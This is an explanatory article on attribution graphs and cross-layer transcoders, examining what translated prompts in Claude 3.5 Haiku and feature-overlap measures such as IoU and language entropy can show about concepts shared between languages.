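# What attribution graphs on a few translated prompts can establish about shared concepts

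## How an attribution graph is made, and what "shared concept" can mean

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a large language model reaches one output on one prompt. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its version of the method in March 2025, and one of its first uses was to study how a model handles different languages. A model that answers the same question in English, French and Chinese might use the same internal machinery each time or separate machinery for each language. The graphs show many of the same internal units active in all three, and researchers have inferred that the model holds concepts in a form common to several languages. How far that inference holds depends on how researchers build the graphs and on what they mean by "shared", which can mean at least five different things.

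### Tokens, layers and features

The models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments, punctuation marks) and output a probability for every possible next token. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn. Most layers have two parts, an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions, so the model's state at the end of a sentence can depend on a word near the beginning. The MLP block processes the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Both blocks add their results to the residual stream. The model uses the final state of the residual stream to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities.

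Examining neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain how a model works, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say that superposition is probably part of the cause. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot reserve a neuron for each.

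The usual remedy is to train a second network that describes the first one's activity with a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the word "capital" or the state of Texas, and people label it by reading the texts on which it is most active. The labels are interpretations and can be loose. For example, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the paper that sets out Anthropic's method, includes a group of features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities. One feature in that group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

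### From transcoder to graph

The second network in Anthropic's method is a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so its features stand in for part of the model's computation. The older sparse autoencoder only re-describes the model's state at one point. "Cross-layer" means that each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

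Write $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The encoder computes the feature activations at that layer:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The decoder then estimates the output $y^{\ell}$ of the MLP block from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

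Training minimises the sum of two terms. One is the reconstruction error over all $L$ layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The other is a penalty on activity, summed over the $N$ features of each layer:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \left\| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \right\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ concatenates all the decoder vectors of feature $i$, and the researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. Because tanh flattens out, the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes more active, so it approximately counts active features. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. The loss has no term for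 meaning or language. Training determines whether one feature serves both "small" and "petit", and the result depends partly on how many features the CLT has.

The replacement model is the original model with the reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs. It is only a rough copy. In an 18-layer research model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. So Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact copy for each prompt they study, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and fix two things at their values from that run: the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its state. Then, at every layer and position, they add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct.

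The local replacement model is built to give exactly the original model's output on that one prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

The graph itself has four kinds of node: active features (each at a particular token position), the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error nodes. An error node stands for the part of an MLP output that the features miss. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret it. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

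$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times the weight of the connection. A source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to its target; with a weight of zero it contributes nothing, however active it is. Since the other nonlinear parts of the model are frozen, the contributions simply add up, and the sum of a feature's incoming edges is its input before the threshold applies. The idea of a linear graph has precedents. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had used one in GPT-2 Small, an early open language model, to study how the model matches brackets and repeats earlier patterns, among other tasks.

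The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of every linear route from source to target. Some routes stay within the residual stream at one position, and their weight is the same on every prompt. Others pass through attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, and their weight depends on where those heads attended on this prompt. Two features may therefore have a strong connection in an English sentence and a weak one in its French translation. The graph would show this difference but not its cause, because the method does not trace how the model computed its attention patterns.

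Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The procedure takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the incoming edges of each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $\tilde{A}$. The influence of each node on each other node, over paths of any length, is then

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I$$

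Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary, and whether a feature appears in the graph depends partly on which threshold is used. On one prompt that asks for an acronym, a node threshold of 0.7 left 27 nodes, the default of 0.8 left 55, and 0.95 left 236.

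In the last step, researchers manually group features that seem to play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. All three matter only because the word starts with D, so researchers combine them into one box in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range they needed. They also acknowledge that grouping by hand probably loses information.

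Other teams have since made graphs for other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that works on the open models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, and the Gemma features come from a separate project, GemmaScope. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used transcoders that the company trained itself for GPT-2 Small. Each transcoder has its own dictionary of features, and the method provides no way to match features across dictionaries. So "the same feature in French and English" has a clear meaning only within one model and one transcoder.

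### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the English prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Austin" with 98% probability. It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorized the ending of a similar sentence in training.

The researchers first sorted the graph's features into groups called supernodes. They put several features that relate to Texas in various contexts, but not to Dallas or Austin in particular, into a "Texas" group. They put a feature that is active on landmarks in central Texas into "say Austin" instead, because its strongest effect on this prompt is to raise the score of the token "Austin". A "say a capital" group holds features that promote the names of capitals in general.

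The resulting diagram supports the two-step account. Dallas features activate the Texas group, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then together raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". But an edge also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", so the diagram shows a shortcut that bypasses Texas alongside the two-step reasoning.

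All of this describes the local replacement model. To test it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues ran interventions in which they changed the activations of a group of features and measured the effects. When they set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

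The researchers traced a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then activated its California features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Swapping in Georgia features produced "Atlanta" (78%). Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria" (92%), "Beijing" (66%) and "Constantinople" (93%), but the researchers had to inject these at a multiplier of eight, compared with two for the US states. They suggest that features for places other than US states may fit the circuit less naturally.

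This is good evidence that something like a slot for "which state" lies between the question and the answer. It is much weaker evidence of how much the slot and the shortcut each contribute to the answer, because the swap overrides the normal computation with artificially strong signals.

Some features in the graph for this English sentence are also active on text in other languages. One feature in the "capital" group is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. Another responds most strongly to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi, Indonesian and German. The evidence so far is a list of texts on which each feature is active and a trace of what it does in English, which is not enough to show that the model has one concept of a capital city for all languages.

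### Five claims

Suppose someone also traces the Dallas prompt in French and finds features familiar from the English graph. The claim "The model shares the concept of Texas between English and French" could then mean any of the following.

1. Activity: the same feature is active in translations of the prompt.
2. Influence: the feature affects the answer in each language.
3. Exchange: a researcher can move features from one language's prompt to the other's, and the answer changes as predicted.
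4. Shared mechanism: the same features have the same connections in both languages and carry a comparable part of the computation.
5. Generality: all of this holds for prompts that nobody has traced.

The claims are listed from weakest to strongest. A stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones, because an exchange might succeed with an English feature that the French prompt never activates on its own.

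For each claim of a shared concept, we also need to specify whether we are counting individual features or groups of them. "Texas" in the Dallas graph is a group of narrower features, and the French prompt might activate a different selection of them, or some that are inactive on the English prompt. The concept would then be shared if we count groups, but perhaps hardly shared if we count features. This ambiguity comes from feature splitting, the tendency of a feature dictionary to represent one concept by several narrower entries, and we can't calculate which way of counting is right.

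A feature can be active without influencing the answer, because an edge is the product of activation and weight. A Texas feature could be active in the French prompt because the prompt mentions Dallas, while the French answer comes entirely from the shortcut. To test how well activation predicts importance, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output. Influence computed from the graph tracked the change best, followed by direct edges to the output, and activation did worst. When Lindsey and colleagues traced a question about antonyms in three languages, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active in all three, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 17 may still have had an effect in some of the prompts, since pruning depends heavily on its threshold, but the count of 10 is more relevant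 to what produced the answers.

Influence does not guarantee that features can be swapped between prompts. The influence score discards signs, so a feature that pushes towards the right answer in English and away from it in French would count as influential in both. The score also describes a feature on its own prompt, alongside the other features active there. A swap tests the feature alongside different features, at a strength the researcher chooses. The strength required can vary even within English. In the Dallas swaps, some replacements needed four times the multiplier of others. So even if Texas features influence the French answer, California features from an English prompt might not turn it into "Sacramento".

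Even if the French swap works, the model could reach the same final token by different routes in the two languages. In English the California features might act mainly through "say Sacramento" features, and in French mainly by a direct effect on the output or through French-specific features that have no English counterpart. Interventions of this kind are too blunt to tell such cases apart. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own experiments, where they usually perturb whole supernodes, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and pick the layer at which the effect is largest. Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from comparing edges, including those that depend on attention, and the amount of influence involved. If the Texas features carried most of the influence in English but only a tenth of it in French, with error nodes supplying the rest, the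 two graphs could show the same connections even though the French graph left most of the computation unexplained.

Even a perfect match between two graphs would cover only one question. The transcoder's features and the weights of routes that stay within the residual stream are the same for every prompt. But which features are active, the attention patterns and the error terms are specific to each prompt, and the route to the answer can change with them. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and describe the selection as biased by what their tools can detect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the twelve, and larger transcoders gave narrower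 features. So a feature that appears in three translations of one sentence may well be missing from the next sentence.

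## The antonym prompt traced in English, French and Chinese

To compare languages, Lindsey and colleagues chose a simpler question than the one about Dallas. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts with the same meaning, in English, French and Chinese, and traced the answer to each. The English prompt is:

> The opposite of "small" is "

It stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to begin the answer. The French prompt, in the wording that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later used to trace the open model Gemma-2-2b, is:

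> Le contraire de "petit" est "

The Chinese prompt is the same question about 小. The answers in English, French and Chinese are "big", "grand" and "大", as listed in *질문에 단어 키워드를 바꾸면 어떻게 될까?*, a Korean blog post about the paper (Soo_Parkle, 2025).

The prompt has three parts: an operation (find the antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. Translation changes only the language. If the model used separate mechanisms for each language, the three graphs should share no features for the operation or the operand. If it used the same mechanisms, the same operation and operand features should appear in all three, and only the language features should differ.

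Lindsey and colleagues call the two kinds of component language-invariant and language-equivariant. Write $x$ for the French prompt and $T(x)$ for its Chinese translation. An invariant component $g$ does the same thing on both prompts:

$$g(T(x)) = g(x)$$

An equivariant component $h$ changes along with the language:

$$h(T(x)) = T'(h(x))$$

Here $T'$ replaces each French-specific feature with its Chinese counterpart. The antonym features would belong to $g$, and a feature for "opening quotation mark in French" would belong to $h$. Real features fit these equations only roughly.

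### The French graph from input to output

The paper examines the French graph in the most detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives "contraire" as several tokens. Early features combine these tokens into a word, a step called detokenization, and the word then activates abstract features that also respond to other languages. Processing after this step depends little on the French spelling.

Many of the features active on the token "petit" seem to respond only to the word itself. Others appear to represent that the word is about size. These size features influence the answer most, so Lindsey and colleagues treat them as the operand.

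The rest of the computation in the diagram happens at the last position, the quotation mark after "est". A group of antonym features is active there in the middle layers. On other texts, these features activate just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective. In the diagram they lead to a group labelled "say large", which promotes words for "large" in more than one language. Lindsey and colleagues draw this connection as a dotted line because the antonym features seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

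A parallel path, which starts much earlier, handles the language. In the first few layers at the last position, some features indicate an opening quotation mark in French text and others the beginning of a French document. English and French can use the same character for the quotation mark, so the model has to identify the language from the words before it, and the fuller French graph suggests that it does. The language features then activate output features for "large" in French, and the model answers "grand". In the Chinese graph, the corresponding features select 大.

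The simplified diagram leaves out a group labelled "predict size", which has a weaker effect than the others. If the label is right, these features make the model more likely to name a size, which would favour "grand" but also "petit". Leaving out a weak group is a reasonable way to keep the diagram readable, but it can hide a difference between languages. If "predict size" contributed twice as much in French as in Chinese, the two simplified diagrams would still look the same. Lindsey and colleagues say that the French structure is broadly similar to those in the other languages. Even their detailed French diagram is simplified, and they link to a rawer version.

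### "Very similar circuits"

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that very similar circuits drive the three answers, "with shared multilingual components, and an analogous language-specific component". A circuit here is a set of features and the connections between them. For the language-specific component, they claim only that French quotation features play the same role in the French graph as Chinese ones do in the Chinese graph, not that the features are the same.

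They call the rest language-independent because the example texts for these features come from many languages, and because 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups are active on all three prompts. Only 10 are in all three pruned graphs.

Both pieces of evidence concern when a feature is active, not what it affects, so they support "shared components" better than "similar circuits". The claim about circuits depends on comparing the three diagrams and on swap experiments, in which the researchers moved groups of features from one prompt to another and got the expected answers.

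*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account for general readers, states the finding more boldly. It says that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages", which suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought.'" In this account, the features for smallness and oppositeness trigger a concept of largeness, which the model then translates into the language of the question. Anthropic takes this as evidence that thinking can happen in a shared space before translation into a particular language.

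The French graph partly fits the account in which the model forms a thought and then translates it. The "say large" features do come before the features for the French word. But the language features are active in the first few layers, before the antonym features in the middle layers, so the model already represents the French context while it works out the answer. The graph looks more like two computations that run side by side and meet near the output. The account also omits the dotted line from its description of how the concept of largeness arises.

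The claim of a shared space is therefore a fairly generous interpretation of the graphs. Anthropic does hedge it with "sometimes" and "a kind of", and acknowledges in the same account that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts.

### What people add to the graph

People supply the labels "antonym", "say large" and "predict size", which are not in the raw graph, and decide which features go into the same supernode. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail, and they call the simplified pictures "subjectively determined".

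This affects the comparison between languages in at least two ways.

A supernode can match across languages even when the features in it differ. Suppose an "antonym" supernode groups four features, A to D. The French prompt activates A, B and C, and the Chinese prompt activates B, C and D. Both diagrams would show an "antonym" box in the same place, with the same arrows, although only two of the four features are active in both languages. The match between boxes is the better description if the four features are narrow variants of one concept, but it hides a real difference between French and Chinese if A and D have different functions.

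Comparing the graphs also requires deciding when two of them contain the same node. A node is a feature at one token position, and sentences in different languages have different positions, so someone has to decide that "petit" in the French prompt corresponds to "small" in the English one. That is easy in a sentence this short but would be harder in a long paragraph, where a translator may reorder clauses or render one word as three.

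Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and supernodes before they measured the results of their interventions, so they could not move a feature from one group to another to make a swap look more successful. This would not stop someone from building the French groups to resemble the English ones. Preventing that would require different people to group each graph without seeing the others.

Anthropic says understanding one circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, which probably helps explain why published comparisons cover so few sentences. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce the labour of labelling supernodes. A fixed procedure would apply the same rules to every language, but it could still group features wrongly. Because it takes finished attribution graphs as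 input, it also cannot recover anything they leave out.

The groups also depend on which units the researchers trace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through a model's own neurons, without training a transcoder. This avoids the errors of an imperfect reconstruction, and it works better than the usual view of neurons would suggest. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost perfectly the preference of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, for the right verb form.

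They also repeated the state capitals case study on the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They found small sets of neurons that encode intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the model's output. Those steps therefore do not seem to depend on the use of transcoder features. It is still unclear whether the antonym groups would also appear if neurons were used instead of features, because finding an opposite is a different task and Llama is a different model from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

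### The other translated prompts

Besides the antonym question, Lindsey and colleagues traced three simple prompts in several languages. They say the key semantic step for each prompt uses the same important nodes in every language. The inputs have no tokens in common across the languages, so the overlap can't be explained by features responding to a string of characters that happens to occur in more than one language. They report the same pattern in other examples they looked at, where language-agnostic features consistently performed what they call the "crux" of the computation.

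These cases make it less likely that the antonym prompt is a fluke. It's hard to say how much less likely, because the finding depends on which nodes count as "important" and which step counts as the "crux". The first depends on how one ranks influence and where one sets the threshold, and the second is a judgement about meaning. The crux lies between recognising the words of the question and choosing the words of the answer, the two places where languages have to differ. A model could therefore share features across languages at the crux of every prompt and still use language-specific features for much of the total computation.

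### What the graphs can support without further experiments

Of the five claims about a shared concept, activity is the easiest to establish. The traces show that many of the same features are active on all three antonym prompts. Researchers could learn this without a graph, from a record of which features were active.

The graphs help with the second claim, that shared features influence the answer. Ten features appear in all three pruned graphs, so they contribute to the answer in each language, at least in the local replacement models. This is hard to reconcile with a separate French Claude and Chinese Claude running in parallel, one of the possibilities Anthropic set out to examine. The influence of these features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself remains a hypothesis until interventions confirm it.

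A graph can suggest which features to exchange between two prompts, but only a swap can show that the exchange works.

The phrase "very similar circuits" seems to imply a shared mechanism. In principle, the three graphs contain much of what is needed to test this, because they give the strength of every connection they trace. But the diagrams compare supernodes, and the method doesn't measure the connection from "antonym" to "say large", which turns "small" into "large". The three graphs agree on what comes before and after this step, but they don't show whether the model performs it in the same way in each language.

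Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The French graph likewise shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku got from "petit" to "grand" in one sentence, but not how it finds opposites in French generally.

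## How features are counted as shared between languages

Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 (74%) are active on all three antonym prompts, which is relevant to activity, the first of the five claims about a shared concept. Only 10 (37%) appear in all three pruned graphs, which is relevant to the second claim, influence.

The denominator of 27 excludes features that the researchers judged to be language-specific, such as those for an opening quotation mark in French, so neither figure is a share of all the features in the graphs. If each prompt also used ten such features of its own, the total would be 57, and the two shares would be 35% and 18%. Excluding these features is reasonable if we want to know whether the antonym step is shared, but not if we want to know how much of the computation is shared.

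With so few features, small labeling decisions also matter. Lindsey and colleagues judged features to be multilingual partly from example texts in many languages, so a feature could enter a multilingual group without being active on all three prompts. Seven did, and leaving out three of them would have raised the 74% to 83%. The researchers also tagged some key nodes by hand so that pruning would keep them, a step specific to this paper that may have affected the count of 10. A node they tagged in the French graph but not in the Chinese one would count as a difference between the languages.

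### Overlap between translated paragraphs

A larger count in the same paper doesn't depend on labels. Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on diverse topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each text. For every paragraph, layer and pair of languages, they computed the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of active features, $A$ and $B$:

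$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If 1,000 features are active in each text and 500 are active in both, the union has 1,500 features and the IoU is 0.33. So an IoU of one third can mean that each text shares half of its features with the other. For two sets of equal size that share a fraction $s$ of their members, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, which is lower than $s$ unless the sets are identical or have nothing in common.

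A difference in the sizes of the two sets lowers the score further. If an English paragraph activates 500 features and its Chinese translation activates the same 500 plus 500 more, the IoU is 0.5, even though the Chinese text activates every feature that the English one does.

Some features are active on almost any text, so even two paragraphs with nothing in common will have an IoU above zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also measured the IoU of unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages. If translations overlap more than unrelated paragraphs do, the difference probably comes from the content the translations share.

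Anthropic found that features near the beginning and end of the model are highly specific to one language, while those in the middle are more language-agnostic. This fits the order of steps in the French antonym graph. Features also overlapped more between languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially when the languages use different scripts. Anthropic describes this as an increase in "shared circuitry" with scale, although IoU counts active features, not the connections between them.

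The paragraphs are much broader evidence than three prompts about the word "small". But they are evidence for activity only, not for influence.

### Longer texts overlap more

When researchers count a feature as active if it is active anywhere in a text, the IoU depends on how long the text is. A longer text gives every feature more chances to be active at least once. Suppose that each feature has a 1% chance of being active at any token, whatever the text is about. The chance that it is active at least once in $n$ tokens is

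$$q = 1 - 0.99^{n}$$

This is 18% for 20 tokens and 87% for 200. The IoU of two unrelated texts is then about $q/(2-q)$, which is 0.10 for the short texts and 0.76 for the long ones, even though the long texts have no more meaning in common. Real features differ enormously in how often they are active and tend to stay active over several neighbouring tokens, so the real numbers will be different, but longer texts will still have a higher IoU.

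A baseline of unrelated paragraphs as long as the translated ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. With a baseline of 0.76, even a perfect translation could score only 0.24 higher, so differences between layers or languages would be hard to see.

In *Circuits Updates*, a collection of short research notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) went back to the translated texts and found that IoU does increase with length. They considered two explanations. Spurious activations or features for things like position in the text might dominate the score. Alternatively, the model might build a fuller representation of the content as the text goes on, and this representation might be more similar across languages.

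To test whether spurious activity explained the trend, Jermyn and Gurnee compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with each other, and then the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average, so the two overlap scores should be similar if spurious activity were the cause. Instead, the last sentences overlapped more than the first. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Jermyn and Gurnee take both results as evidence that the model has a richer understanding later in the text. They ask readers to treat their notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

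Comparing single sentences gives fairly good evidence that a fuller representation contributes to the trend, but weaker evidence that spurious activity does not. The test holds text length roughly constant, so it removes the effect of extra chances for spurious activity instead of measuring it. Both explanations could be partly right for whole paragraphs. Researchers comparing languages would do best to use texts of matched length or look at only one position.

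### A floor and a ceiling

An IoU of 0.4 between a sentence and its translation is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling to compare it with. The floor is the overlap between unrelated texts in the same two languages, and the ceiling is the overlap between a sentence and a paraphrase in the same language. Rewording a sentence in English also changes which features are active, so if a translation scores below 1, some of the loss may come from the change of wording rather than the change of language.

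*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts between them, so the script can change while the words stay the same. A language model wrote paraphrases, and native speakers checked them. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases without changes but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest.

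Karne ran the sentences through Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, and recorded the features of a sparse autoencoder at the last token of each sentence. These are mean IoU scores over all 62 layers (Karne uses the other common name for the measure, the Jaccard index):

| Pair of texts | What differs | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
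| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian versions, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | Script, language, wording and meaning | 0.13 |

The Russian paraphrases are translations of the English ones. Comparing the original English sentence with each version of the paraphrase therefore isolates the effect of translation quite well. In English the score is 0.63, and in Russian it is 0.39. With 0.13 as the floor and 0.63 as the ceiling, the translated paraphrase gets about half of the way:

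$$\frac{0.39 - 0.13}{0.63 - 0.13} = 0.52$$

Karne compares the score for paraphrases with a ceiling of 1, the score of a text compared with itself. On that scale, the translated paraphrase would score only 30% of the way from floor to ceiling. This lower number combines the effects of translation and rewording, because it includes the loss of features that a change of wording would have switched off in any language.

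By either calculation, translations share clearly more features than unrelated sentences do. The overlap varies considerably around the mean, and between English and Russian it peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The absolute numbers are also small, with an average of 22 features active per sentence at one middle layer. If two sentences each activate 22 features, an IoU of 0.39 means they share 12 or 13, and an IoU of 0.13 means they share about five.

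The choice of the last token seems to matter. Karne also averaged over positions and got the same ordering of the comparisons, but only the last token separated them cleanly from their baselines. We would expect this if counts over a whole text pick up many features unrelated to its specific meaning. However, the last token is usually a full stop in all three languages, so some of the overlap may come from features for the end of a sentence. Unrelated sentences end the same way, so the floor should account for most of this.

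The floor is more demanding when the unrelated texts are closer in topic. Karne paired each sentence with one of similar length on a different subject. Two paragraphs that make different claims about Texas would be a harder test, because they would share features for Texas but differ in meaning. If translations still overlapped more than such pairs, the shared features would have to represent something more specific than the topic.

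The antonym counts have no control of either kind. For a floor, Lindsey and colleagues could count how many of the 27 features are active on a French prompt that asks for a synonym of "petit". For a ceiling, they could reword the English prompt as "The antonym of 'small' is". If only 21 of the 27 features were active on both English versions, finding 20 active across three languages would mean translation makes almost no difference beyond that of rewording. If all 27 were active on both, the seven features not shared across the three languages would be an effect of language.

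### The language entropy score

IoU describes a pair of texts, whereas Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) used an entropy-based measure to describe a single feature in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on various mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model, and measured how evenly each feature's activity is spread over the five languages.

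They split text into sequences of 16 tokens and count a feature as active in a sequence if it is active on at least one token. Write $A_l(f)$ for the number of sequences in language $l$ in which feature $f$ is active. The share of language $l$ is

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}$$

and the language entropy score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f) \log p_l(f)$$

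A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. A feature with half of its activity in English and half in French scores $\log 2 / \log 5$, or 0.43, while a feature with 80% of its activity in English and 5% in each of the other four languages scores higher, at 0.48.

An entropy score can rate a feature that mostly responds to English as more multilingual than one that English and French share equally, because small amounts of activity in many languages raise entropy. That activity might be noise, or come from English names in Arabic text. An average score of 0.45 for a layer could come from features of either kind. One remedy is to count the languages that each account for at least, say, 10% of a feature's activity. That count is two for the feature shared by English and French, and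 one for the mostly English feature.

Even a score of 1 doesn't establish a shared concept, because the score doesn't depend on whether the feature is active on texts with the same meaning. A feature could respond to a word for "river" in French and an unrelated word in Arabic. Harrasse and colleagues found something like this in the earliest layers, where some features that respond mostly to a single token also tend to respond to unrelated tokens. IoU on translations is the better test because it compares texts with the same content.

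The score also depends on the sample of text. Harrasse and colleagues computed it once on a large sample with equal amounts of each language and once on the 100 sequences that activate each feature most strongly. A feature that is active equally often in all five languages, but always most strongly in English, would score 1 on the large sample and 0 on the top 100. In their data, the top-100 scores were consistently lower, but both sets of scores followed the same overall trend across layers, peaking in the middle.

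Another of their counts shows why the criterion for sharing needs to be exact. They call a feature specific to a language if it is active on at least 3% of tokens and if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. They report that English and the other languages have 77% to 84% of such features in common, and that the non-English languages in one of the models have 89% in common on average. As printed, the definition almost rules this out. Each sequence is in one language, so a feature can be specific to both French and German only if exactly half of the sequences that activate it are French and the other half are German. The percentages probably come from a different criterion, and it's hard to draw conclusions from them without knowing what it is.

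### Thresholds and weights

All of these counts need a rule for when a feature is active, usually any value above zero. With JumpReLU, that means any value above the feature's learned threshold. At the middle layer mentioned above, Karne found that the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold and that only 11.6% of active features were within 10% of it, so barely active features are unlikely to have produced most of the overlap.

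A strict threshold can also exaggerate small differences. For example, a feature might have a threshold of 340, close to the median at that layer. If its value is 350 on an English sentence and 330 on the Russian translation, it counts as active only in English. Judging by the 11.6%, such near misses should be a minority, but they would all lower the measured overlap.

Weak activations had a larger effect on the language entropy score in Llama-3.2-1B, the existing open model to which Harrasse and colleagues also applied their method. The score jumps in the model's last layer, where they found that some features have small activations that hardly change the transcoder's reconstruction but greatly change the score. Measured multilinguality can therefore rise because of activity that has little effect on the transcoder's output.

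One response is to weight each feature's score by how often the feature is active, as Harrasse and colleagues do when they average over a layer. This can change the result a lot. Suppose a layer has nine features that each score 0.9 and are active on 1% of tokens, and one feature that scores 0.1 and is active on half of all tokens. The plain average is 0.82, while the weighted average is 0.22. Both are valid, but the weighted average describes the typical activation rather than the typical feature.

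For the question of what produces an answer, influence is a better weight than frequency. Let $w_i$ and $w'_i$ be the influence of feature $i$ in the French and Chinese graphs. A standard weighted version of IoU is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(w_i, w'_i)}{\sum_i \max(w_i, w'_i)}$$

Suppose the French graph has three features with influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The Chinese graph has the same three, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and a fourth at 0.6. Three of the four features are in both graphs, so the ordinary IoU is 0.75. The weighted IoU is 0.4 divided by 1.6, or 0.25, because the most influential feature in each language has little or no influence in the other. Weighting can also raise the score, if the two languages share one very influential feature and differ in many that have little influence. The count of 10 out of 27 is a crude form of weighting that gives features a weight of one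 if they survive pruning and zero if they don't.

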